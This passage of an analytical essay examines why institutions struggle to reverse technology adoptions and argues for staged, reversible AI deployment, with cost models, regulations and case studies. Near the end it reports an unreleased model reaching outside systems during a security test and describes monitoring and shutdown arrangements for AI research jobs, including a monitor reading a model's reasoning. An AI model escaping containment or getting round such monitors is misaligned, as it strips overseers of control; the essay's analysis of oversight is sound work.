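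Withdrawals also succeeded about as often as replacements, although withdrawal should be harder. This is probably because institutions mostly tried to withdraw where it was easy, such as by going back to paper ballots or shared laptops. No large American hospital has recently chosen to go back to paper records, and the Pentagon expanded its use of AI while it removed Claude.

### The causes, ranked

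Any ranking of the causes based on thirteen cases is a matter of judgment, especially since several usually operate together. But some cases differ in ways that help separate the causes.

Losing the fallback did the most to prevent withdrawal. Canada had cut its experienced pay advisers and labor wards had lost much of their skill at listening to the fetal heart, and neither has gone back. Withdrawal went ahead in five of the six cases where the fallback survived or was easy to revive. The Dutch case suggests that the time needed to rebuild a fallback matters more than whether it is still in use, since counting ballots by hand is far quicker to learn than a pay adviser's job.

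Interdependence with other systems was the next biggest obstacle to reversal, and probably the biggest for replacements. The removal of Claude offers the clearest comparison. Most civilian agencies carried out the order within days, but the Defense Department, which had built workflows on the model, took until the fall. Interdependence also explains why schools find it easier to take laptops away from kindergartners than from pupils who take state exams online.

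A third cause is that staff feel a technology's benefits every day, while its harms are harder to notice. A fetal monitor saves a nurse trips to the bedside on every shift, but nobody on the ward can tell which cesareans it caused. Cueing helps a child get through a sentence now, but the reading problems appear years later in another teacher's classroom. At Cedars-Sinai, by contrast, the doctors felt the burden themselves with every order, and the system lasted three months.

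Training ranks fourth among the obstacles to reversal. It took more than half of Ohio's reading budget, but the growth of phonics teaching suggests that a few years of funding can provide much of what is needed. Professional identity is harder to judge. Doctors and teachers may resent being told that they have practiced badly, but few of the studies separate that resentment from a lack of skill, so there is little evidence that identity matters on its own.

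Liability and contracts were the smallest obstacles to reversal. Fear of lawsuits helps keep fetal monitors in use, but it hardly appears in the other cases. Contracts mattered even less. The VA could leave its contract every year and chose to stay, and Ireland scrapped its voting machines despite long storage leases.

### Was the technology worth keeping?

The simplest alternative explanation, that institutions kept these technologies because they were useful, fits some cases well. Laptops for high school essays and research, Brazil's electronic voting, and electronic health records in general all seem to do enough good to justify the trouble. Usefulness may also explain part of the VA's decision, if the new system keeps improving.

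Phoenix is different because it became worth keeping only after the government had dismantled the alternative. Once the advisers had gone, repairing the system was probably cheaper in the short run than any other option. But the C$5 billion the government has spent suggests that it wouldn't choose Phoenix if it were starting over.

Of all the cases, usefulness does least to explain why doctors kept using tight blood-sugar control, since the looser target was both safer and less work. Some doctors may have doubted that the trial applied to their own patients, but that would justify exceptions, not continuing tight control at the same rate. Fetal monitoring is an intermediate case, because it prevents some seizures and may be the best option on wards with too few nurses.

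### Are decision-makers biased?

Psychologists expect people to keep a technology too long for two well-known reasons. The sunk cost effect is a tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, then found that both trips were on the same weekend. The students were told to assume they would enjoy Wisconsin more, and the money was gone either way, but 33 chose Michigan.

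In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold theater season tickets for $15 or, to randomly chosen buyers, at a discount of $2 or $7. During the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in each discount group. This difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only because they used a one-sided test, and it disappeared in the second half of the season. If the effect of past spending fades within months, it can't explain practices that last for decades, though one theater's customers are weak evidence for a general rule.

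The most dramatic result in "The Psychology of Sunk Cost" came from asking students to imagine an airline company developing a plane that radar can't detect, just after a rival has launched a better one. When the company had already spent 90 percent of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the rest to finish the plane. When it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 said they would spend $1 million to develop one, and the result was identical when the price was $10 million.

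But neither comparison quite matches the first choice, in which $1 million completes a $10 million project. Finishing a nearly complete project costs less than starting one, and a sensible manager would take that into account. The students' answers may therefore combine a bias with a reasonable calculation. Institutions, too, can be right to finish a half-built system that they should never have started.

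Barry Staw (1976) studied a related tendency called escalation of commitment. Business students played an executive who gave extra money to one of two divisions, then saw how both had performed and divided a further $20 million between them. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice. Staw concluded that people invest further to justify a decision they feel responsible for.

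This result has not held up well. Michał Białek and colleagues, in Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers, about 50 percent more people than in Staw's sample. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, the team did not ask people to justify their choice in writing, which may have strengthened the original effect. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this failed replication and a 2022 study with mixed results. Earlier attempts to repeat the finding also had inconsistent results.

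People may not respond to past effort as they do to past spending. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe direct replications that failed to find a sunk cost effect for mental work, so it is less certain that staff keep a system merely because they worked hard to learn it.

The evidence for status quo bias is firmer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a plain list of options. Others saw the same options with one of them described as the current arrangement. From the results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated how much an option gains from being the current one:

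| | Share each option would get on a plain list | Share for the current option | Share for each alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50 percent | 59 percent | 41 percent |
| Four options | 25 percent | 38.5 percent | 20.5 percent |

Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that status quo bias grew with the number of options and shrank when people had a strong preference. They also found it in how Harvard employees chose health plans and how faculty around the country divided their pension contributions.

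In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the decisions in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, and found clear support for the bias in three. For a question about dividing a road-safety budget, the odds of choosing an option were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current arrangement. The bias was weak or absent in the fourth decision, where people chose the color of a car they had ordered. They point out that changing the color costs nothing and carries no uncertainty. Part of what looks like bias in the other decisions may therefore be ordinary caution about the trouble and risk of changing.

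Of the cases, blood-sugar control best fits status quo bias, because switching cost almost nothing and no vendor stood in the way. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested that in real life people may not notice they have a decision to make. A nurse who follows a written protocol on every shift is in that position, and so is a doctor who never has a reason to reconsider it.

The sunk-cost explanation fits Ireland's voting machines best, because the government kept paying to store them while listing them as an asset in its accounts. But other institutions, such as Cedars-Sinai and Broward County, abandoned large investments without much hesitation.

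One practical remedy is to have someone other than the person who chose the technology decide whether to continue using it. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it. The German judges and Virginia board members who ended the use of voting machines had neither bought the machines nor had to pay for replacements, so these cases can't show which of those facts made the decision easier.

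### Did politics or vendors block the exit?

Politics delayed some reversals. Virginia's legislature refused to pay for new voting machines, and Congress made it expensive for hospitals to abandon electronic records. Each additional hospital that adopts the VA's new records system makes the department's promise to finish by 2031 harder to abandon.

But politics pushed reversals forward at least as often as it held them back. A president ordered the removal of Claude, state legislatures banned cueing, and Dutch ministers and a court ended electronic voting. Political pressure seems to better explain when an institution acts than how hard the change will be. The Pentagon's order was forceful, but the work still took seven months.

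Vendors were less of an obstacle to reversal than one might expect. Neither the maker of the Dutch voting machines nor the Reading Recovery Council stopped a reversal by going to court. Heinemann adapted by adding phonics to its programs. Oracle probably has the most influence of the vendors, because the VA has committed to finishing the rollout with its product.

It matters more who bears the burden of a reversal, because one that is quick for the people who order it can still leave others with the work or expense. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o in a day because users had to rebuild their own work. Similarly, when Dutch and Virginian officials ended the use of voting machines, local governments bore the cost.

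None of the three rival explanations accounts for all the cases. Usefulness fits electronic records and high-school laptops best, status quo bias fits blood-sugar control, and political commitment fits the VA's restart. For Phoenix and fetal monitoring, the loss of the fallback explains more than any of the three.

### Three studies of abandoned algorithms

Researchers have also collected much larger sets of abandoned systems, mostly algorithms for making or informing decisions in governments and companies, such as which benefit claims to investigate.

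Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, a report from the Data Justice Lab, a British research group, found 61 automated government systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. More than half concerned policing and the law. The list is broader than it sounds, because 18 of the 61 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, mostly of facial recognition. Of the other 43, agencies stopped 3 during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after putting the system to use. Most systems had more than one reason for ending:

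| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
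| The company stopped offering it | 3 |

Doubts about whether a system works are the most common reason institutions reverse an adoption, which somewhat supports the idea that they keep what they find useful. But such doubts can take years to bring about a reversal. Australia's "robodebt" system, which led the welfare service to wrongly accuse people of owing it money, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and lawsuits.

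Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to end the use of an algorithm. Only 24 of the 40 systems had been abandoned when they wrote. They describe six stages, which can overlap or repeat:

1. Discovery, when people learn that a system exists or does harm.
2. Diagnosis, when critics gather evidence.
3. Dissemination, when they publicize it.
4. Dialogue with the system's owner.
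5. Decision, whether to repair the system, drop it or leave it alone.
6. Death, when the owner winds the system down and people seek redress for past harm.

This sequence fits the Dutch campaign against voting machines, but it doesn't fit the Fresno laptop case well because the district acted on its own repair bills. The stages describe public campaigns rather than reversal in general.

Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into important official processes. They call this a "domino effect," and it matches the interdependence ranking above. In Arkansas, the state used an algorithm to set home-care hours for people with disabilities, and many had their hours cut. Ending its use took three years and a court ruling, and officials then had to train human assessors quickly. British exam boards could more easily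 scrap grades set by an algorithm because they could use the grades teachers had already given the same students.

Lawsuits were slow and expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose benefits had been cut worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on expert advice. Press attention could work much faster. Oregon's human services department dropped an algorithm for screening reports of child neglect within about two weeks of an Associated Press story, after a four-year project.

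For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found 91 cases in which someone had abandoned a system, 77 of them after deployment. They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 abandoned systems and 5 that they thought their organizations should have abandoned but didn't. The counts in the table come from the study's summary and differ from those in its main text by up to seven cases.

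| Reason | 91 cases from the incident database | 17 cases from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89 percent) | 3 (18 percent) |
| Feedback or protest from those affected | 45 (49 percent) | 8 (47 percent) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41 percent) | 1 (6 percent) |
| Technical problems in development or use | 23 (25 percent) | 14 (82 percent) |
| Organizational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 (11 percent) | 9 (53 percent) |
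| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 (4 percent) | 9 (53 percent) |

The two columns differ so much because the cases came from different sources. A database of incidents mostly records scandals in systems already in use. The survey mostly captured projects that teams dropped before launch because the data were poor or the work cost too much. Several of those teams found it easier to buy a product than to build one, so they replaced their own system with somebody else's and kept the practice.

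Publicly stated reasons can also be incomplete. When Stanford took down its language model Alpaca, critics worried about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it online. All three studies are therefore better evidence of what people say about ending a system than of what finally made them end it. They also count reasons for leaving, which differ from obstacles to leaving. Only Johnson and colleagues examine those obstacles directly.

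### The attempts nobody recorded

A study of cancelled systems can't tell us how often institutions try to cancel a system and fail. Redden and colleagues found critical media coverage in 24 of their 61 cases, or 39 percent, but to judge whether coverage helped, we would also need to know how common it was among failed attempts. Suppose another 100 agencies tried to cancel a system and failed. If reporters had covered 39 of those failures, coverage would have been equally common in both groups, and there would be no sign that it helped. If they had covered only 5, coverage would appear to help a lot.

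Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems, of which 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use, so their set allows some comparison. But 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns, because they chose cases with enough public documentation to build a timeline, and campaigns that attract attention are probably more likely to succeed. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one organization had dropped it. Dozens of American police departments used the crime-prediction software PredPol, and the company went on selling it after some cities cancelled their contracts.

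Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases also don't show that only 4 percent of troubled systems end in abandonment. Many entries in the database concern a single incident, and an owner may have fixed the fault or shut the system down later without anyone updating the record. The five systems they say "should have been" abandoned come closest to showing failed attempts at reversal, because in each case someone inside the organization thought the system should be stopped, but it stayed in use. Other sources rarely mention officials who argue for dropping a system and are overruled in a meeting.

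The thirteen cases in the comparison table are skewed toward well-documented ones. Phoenix and the VA's record system are there because auditors wrote long reports about them. Most schools and hospitals that quietly stop using a product, or try to and give up, leave no such record. The table can help explain why particular reversals were costly, but it can't show how common costly reversals are.

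Niven's study of blood-sugar control avoided much of this problem because it followed all 113 intensive care units it began with, whether or not anyone tried to change. Researchers could do the same for AI by listing every agency that adopts a system in a given year and checking each one regularly. Redden and colleagues recommend that governments keep public registers of their automated systems, which would supply such a list. The registers would also need to record proposals to stop using a system, including rejected ones.

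## Deploying AI in stages that can be undone

By the time Canada's government recognized how badly Phoenix was failing, it no longer had the means to go back. David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in England, described this general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. Once they can see the effects, he wrote, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming."

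Rules often arrive late for the same reason. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) points out that video games got age ratings 18 years after parents began to worry about violence in them. Slow politics probably also caused some of that delay.

Staged deployment is one way to ease the dilemma. An institution extends a technology in steps and decides after each one whether to go on, hold or stop. The early steps should reveal some of its effects while few people depend on it. But this helps only if the effects of a small deployment help predict those of a large one, and if the institution can still act on what it learns.

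### What it is worth to keep a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out part of the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. An owner who waits can still develop the land next year, but she can't restore it once she has developed it. So if she expects to learn more about its value, she should develop less today than the average costs and benefits suggest, even if she doesn't mind risk.

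Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by building. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and the company should count its loss as part of the factory's cost.

Waiting to adopt a technology is useful only if new information arrives in the meantime. A hospital learns how an AI system affects its own wards mostly by using it there, so it learns little by waiting. A small trial provides some of that information and leaves most of the choice open.

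### A two-period example

Suppose an institution could use an AI system for two periods. There is a 70 percent chance that the system is worth $10 million in each period and a 30 percent chance that it does a net harm of $20 million. Nobody can tell which until the institution has used it for one period. Reversing a full deployment costs R.

If the institution deploys the system everywhere at once, it gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average in the first period. In the second, it gains another 10 if the system is good, or pays R to get rid of it if the system is harmful:

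1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3R = 8 − 0.3R

This formula holds for R up to 20. Above that, the institution would be locked in, because it would lose less by keeping the harmful system than by removing it.

If it starts with a pilot of one-tenth the size, the first period's gain and the cost of reversal both shrink to a tenth. A good system still goes everywhere in the second period:

0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1R = 7.1 − 0.03R

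| Cost of full reversal (R) | Full deployment | One-tenth pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 3.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

When reversal is free, full deployment is better because the pilot only delays the benefits. Staging is better once the cost of reversal, R, exceeds about 3.3, a third of what a good system earns in one period. At R = 20, full deployment is still worth 2, so a manager who asked only whether it beat doing nothing would approve it and give up the additional 4.5 that staging would be worth.

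Real pilots miss things. Let d be the chance that the pilot detects the harm when the system is harmful. At R = 20, the institution pays 2 to stop the pilot if it detects the harm. If it doesn't, the institution deploys the system everywhere and loses 20. Staging is then worth

7.1 − 0.3 × [2d + 20(1 − d)] = 1.1 + 5.4d

This is better than the 2 from full deployment if d is more than one in six. When reversal costs less, the pilot must detect the harm more reliably. At R = 10, it must do so about two times in three, because an institution that deployed everywhere would find the harm after one period and could leave at a moderate cost. A pilot that often misses the harm can therefore be worse than deploying everywhere without one.

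Sometimes another institution's experience can replace a pilot. If a hospital could learn the truth for free from a trial elsewhere, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than its own pilot is worth whenever R is above 3.3. But if every hospital waits for the others, nobody runs the trial. That is a good argument for publicly funding the first few trials and for the hospitals that run them to publish their findings.

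### Keeping and rehearsing the fallback

In the example, R is fixed, but an institution can lower it by keeping its fallback. Lowering R from 20 to 5 adds 4.5 to the value of full deployment, but only 0.45 to the value of staging with a reliable pilot. So an institution that can't run a reliable pilot should spend more on its fallback.

The main cost is staff. Suppose AI lets a benefits office handle its claims with 60 caseworkers instead of 100, and the office keeps 20 of the other 40 for two years. At $80,000 a year each, that costs $3.2 million. Managers will want to cut those jobs sooner, especially if saving on staff was the reason for buying the system, as it was with Phoenix.

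Some agencies can no longer deploy AI in ways they can undo. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department, which is trying to do more with AI and fewer resources, considers it untenable to keep a human in the loop because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency with too few people to check its AI is unlikely to have enough to take over the AI's work.

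A fallback also needs rehearsal, because hospitals often had backup procedures for computer outages that staff didn't follow. A colonoscopy clinic could rehearse by working without AI one day in ten. If the AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, as in the randomized trials, the clinic would miss growths in about 8 more patients per 1,000 examined than if it used AI every day. It could avoid that harm by rehearsing on simulated cases or recorded videos instead, though these would probably be less realistic.

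### Stop conditions and expiry dates

A stop condition is a measurable result, chosen in advance, that requires the institution to stop using the AI. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office get 4 percent of claims wrong. Before its pilot begins, the office could commit to stopping if a monthly check of 400 randomly chosen decisions finds 24 errors or more. An AI that errs as often as the caseworkers would reach that limit in about 3 percent of months, and one that errs twice as often would reach it in about 95 percent.

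At 15 minutes a claim, these checks would take 100 hours a month. Even a sound system would have about a one in three chance of hitting the limit at least once in a year. The office should therefore treat the limit as a reason to pause and investigate, and set a separate condition for abandoning the AI. Johnson and colleagues make the same distinction between repairing an algorithm and abandoning it.

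An expiry date ends permission to use the AI unless someone renews it, so status quo bias favors ending the use rather than continuing it. But each renewal requires a review, and a supplier may charge more for a short contract. Staff may also put less effort into learning a tool that could be withdrawn in a year. An expiry date does little good once leaving has become too expensive. The VA stayed with Oracle even though their contract came up for renewal every year.

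### A second vendor

An institution that relies on one supplier, as the Pentagon did with Claude, can prepare a second. The work is in retesting each task whenever either vendor releases a new version. If an office has 50 tasks that use AI, each takes four hours to retest, and its two vendors release eight new versions a year between them, testing will take 1,600 hours a year, which is most of one employee's time. Testing only the ten tasks whose interruption would do the most harm would cut that to 320 hours.

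A second vendor won't help an office that decides AI should not judge claims at all, because that office needs caseworkers.

### Staging by depth

Most rollouts are measured by users or sites, but the number of users is a poor guide to how hard it would be to stop. In 2025, more than three-quarters of the largest US agencies gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an official said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. An agency could probably switch off most of these chatbots in a day, but not one that its staff had built other tools on, as Pentagon staff had with Claude.

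The benefits office could therefore also stage its AI by depth:

| Stage | How the office uses AI | What stopping would take |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | Caseworkers may ask it for a draft | Closing the program |
| Routine | It drafts every decision, and workloads assume this | Restoring hours or accepting delays |
| Connected | The payment system reads its output directly | Rebuilding the link and checking recent payments |
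| Sole method | The office has cut its caseworkers | Hiring and training, perhaps for years |

Before moving to the next stage in the table, the office would try working for a week as it did in the stage before its current one. If it couldn't manage, it would know it had become more dependent on AI than it planned. These trials would delay the largest savings, which usually come at the last stage.

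### What existing rules require

Under *Article 20* of the EU's AI Act, a supplier that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the law must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organizations using it. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and medical devices.

In EU product law, withdrawing a product means halting its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from people who already have it. The VA's pause resembled a withdrawal, since it left five hospitals with the new system. A recall would remove the system, but a hospital would still need something else to use the next morning. Article 20 makes the supplier responsible for withdrawals and recalls, and the supplier can't provide that replacement.

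The article doesn't take effect until December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those covered by product-safety law, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. A 2026 regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also aims to narrow the definition of a "safety component," which would leave fewer systems in the high-risk group.

American federal agencies already have such a rule. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to adopt seven minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, continued monitoring and human review of appeals. If a system doesn't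 comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The memo excludes national security systems, and its high-impact rules don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

None of the seven practices requires an agency to keep staff who can do the work without AI. The right of appeal helps a little, because someone must be able to decide appealed claims by hand. But if only one applicant in fifty appeals, the agency needs far fewer reviewers than it would need to decide every claim by hand.

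The memo also encourages small trials by exempting pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and an official has approved them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot where possible. Agencies need only apply the practices to pilots "where practicable," which removes a firm duty to test and monitor when they most need to find faults. As a result, agencies will probably learn very little from some pilots.

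The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, asks organizations to decide who can switch off a badly performing system, plan how to retire systems safely, and consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. The framework is voluntary, so an organization under pressure to save money can skip these steps.

### The April 2026 deadline

American federal agencies had to bring their high-impact AI systems into compliance or stop using them by April 3, 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The VA said its 90 high-impact systems complied, after it had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired a pilot.

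Other agencies relabeled systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft assistants at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These may have been fair corrections, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights. But relabeling a system is much easier than stopping it or bringing it up to standard, so agencies have a reason to relabel even systems that are high-impact. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

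The annual list of federal AI uses gives some idea of how often this happens. Agencies labeled 12 percent of the about 3,600 uses in 2025, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact even though the rules presumed they were, which is about one exception for every four uses that kept the label. Agencies had also retired about 9 percent of the uses on the list, but that number includes small projects that ended for ordinary reasons.

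Later guidance made exceptions easier to claim. In August 2026, the government's personnel agency said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The memo lists access to employment as a high-impact subject, so the exception depends on officials treating the AI as a minor part of the decision.

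Homeland Security went further with a directive that took effect in September, which lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's AI rules, including its bans, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers have no expiry date and need no independent review. The waivers must still follow government-wide policy, which requires officials to recertify waivers for high-impact systems every year. This yearly check should limit the damage in high-impact cases, but it may not protect the department's own bans.

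### AI that steps aside

Bhatt and Sargeant propose building the limits into the software, an approach they call algorithmic resignation. An organization decides in advance when its AI will withhold help and leave the decision to a person. It might do so when the AI is uncertain, when the user is experienced enough to do better alone, or when a professional rule requires human judgment.

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims. The AI is confident about 800 of them and gets 4 percent of those wrong. It is uncertain about the other 200 and gets 25 percent of those wrong, while caseworkers would get 10 percent of them wrong. If the AI decides every claim, it makes 32 + 50 = 82 errors. If caseworkers decide the uncertain claims instead, the total falls to 32 + 20 = 52 errors, and at half an hour per claim the caseworkers spend 100 hours on them.

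The arrangement also gives caseworkers regular practice, so it is an inexpensive way to keep part of a fallback. But they would see only the hardest claims. New caseworkers usually learn on easy ones, so it would help if the office sent caseworkers some of those as well.

The proposal depends on the AI detecting when it is likely to be wrong. It also needs managers who will accept a slower service. Bhatt and Sargeant acknowledge that employees may want more or less AI than their organization does. They suggest a warning where a ban seems too strong or would treat staff unequally. A warning is easier to introduce, but staff can ignore it more easily on a busy day.

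### How OpenAI halts its own models

AI companies face a version of the same problem while they develop new models. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The company would not release a model at the High level until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level would also need safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on these decisions, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

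One sign of the Critical level is that a model can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target without human guidance. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that point until it had set suitable standards for its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts questioned whether the company had already passed its own limits. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a security test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

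Pausing one run was probably expensive, but it is a much narrower step than halting development. The episode shows a weakness of letting a company write its own stop conditions, since it can also rewrite them. Even so, the written condition gave outsiders something to hold the company to. According to Fortune, the EU AI Act now requires the leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a faster way to stop individual jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

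1. A monitoring model reads what the other model is thinking and doing, and raises an alarm or pauses the job if it finds a problem.
2. It sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the computers that run the model check its permission and refuse.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because those computers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it works again.

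A benefits office can't copy that last feature unless it has caseworkers ready to take over, since refusing every request would leave people without money. OpenAI can use it because few people outside the company depend on a research job, and staff can usually restart one later. Stopping the output also doesn't undo what a model has already done, and in 35 seconds a fast model could send a file or change a password.

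Control Room covers research but not ChatGPT, for which OpenAI has separate arrangements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and release to customers. During research, models train without internet access, and training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The stages before release keep the model contained while OpenAI tests it. But withdrawing a model is much harder after release, when customers start to build on it, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o.

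OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any training run of the kind the company paused in August. Ideally, this documentation would match the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power, which set out the evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now, partly because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

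### Harms that a pilot misses

Some harms appear only when many people use a system. If one office uses a biased hiring tool, it turns away a few good applicants, who can apply elsewhere. If every employer in a city buys the same tool, the same people may find no work. A pilot in one office would miss this harm. At R = 20 in the two-period example, a pilot that never detects harm is worth 1.1, compared with 2 for full deployment.

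When a small pilot might miss a harm, the best solution is usually a larger pilot. In the same example, a reliable half-size pilot is worth 4.5. That is less than the 6.5 from a reliable one-tenth pilot, because a larger trial does more harm and costs more to undo, but it is better than a one-tenth pilot that catches the harm less than about 63 percent of the time. An institution that suspects a harm will appear only at scale should therefore add a stage between the one-tenth pilot and full deployment.

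Other harms take time to appear. Reading Recovery's pupils did better than comparison pupils after first grade but worse by third and fourth grade. Institutions can't reasonably pilot every product for that long, so they also have to keep measuring after full deployment, with a comparison group where possible, and keep enough of their fallback to switch back if harms appear late.

### Competition and delay

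A company that deploys in stages may lose customers to one that doesn't. If that loss is 3 in the two-period example, staging is the better choice only if R exceeds about 14, instead of 3.3. A careful company may therefore reasonably decide not to stage its deployment unless its competitors do too.

A company that deploys AI in stages would lose nothing to its rivals if they had to do the same. This is the argument for common rules, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Large companies can also gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, so their support doesn't show that a particular rule is good. Competition is a weaker excuse for a public hospital or benefits office to rush, because it won't lose patients or claimants by spending an extra year on a pilot.

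Delay harms people even without competition. In the example, a good system would produce a benefit of 10 in the first period if fully deployed, but the pilot produces only 1. If the system detects cancers, people will die because the institution started with a pilot.

Staging isn't always worth that. With R = 20 and a harm of 20, it is better than full deployment only if the chance that the system is harmful is above one in five. At one in ten, full deployment is worth 14 and staging 9.5. An institution with good evidence from elsewhere that a system works, and a tolerable worst case, should deploy it without staging. But if the system is irreversible and the harm is 50 per period, staging is worth 8.9 and full deployment 8, even at the same one in ten chance. So the case for staging is strongest for systems that could do severe and lasting damage, even if that is unlikely.

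### Models that change during the trial

A school could spend a year testing an AI tutor and find that the company has replaced the model twice. The results would then apply to a product the school can no longer buy. Safety rules also change quickly. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework within about 16 months of publishing it.

An institution can ask its supplier to keep one version unchanged throughout the trial, as Anthropic did in its deliveries to the military. The institution then goes without improvements, including some security fixes. The contract also has to specify how long the version will stay available, since OpenAI gave ChatGPT users only 15 days' notice before permanently retiring GPT-4o.

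The other approach is to treat each update as a small replacement. The benefits office could keep 500 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows and run every new version on them before using it. If the new version does as well as the old one, the office stays at its current stage. If not, it goes back one stage. The American memo already tells agencies to reassess high-impact systems after significant changes. A fixed set of claims won't reveal a kind of mistake that the old model never made, so the office would still need its monthly checks.

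Model changes are another good reason to stage a deployment by depth. What the office learns about its dependence on the AI, such as whether caseworkers can still decide a claim by hand, stays useful when the model changes.

### When the power to reverse wears away

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even step-by-step AI development, without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI, could lead to catastrophe because people would slowly lose influence over the systems that society runs on. If AI does more of the work of governments and companies, those organizations need people less, and people have less power to change what they do.

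Staging might even hide this. Suppose the benefits office has 100 trained caseworkers and cuts a tenth of those remaining each year, after checking that service hasn't suffered. It passes the check every time, but after ten years it has 35 caseworkers, too few to take back the work, although no single cut looked decisive. The office can guard against this by comparing each stage with the starting point instead of the previous year, and by setting a minimum number of caseworkers that no annual review may reduce.

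That works only while someone has the will and power to enforce the minimum. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which the officials, voters and courts that would order a reversal also depend on AI. They conclude that preventing this would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which no single institution could arrange.

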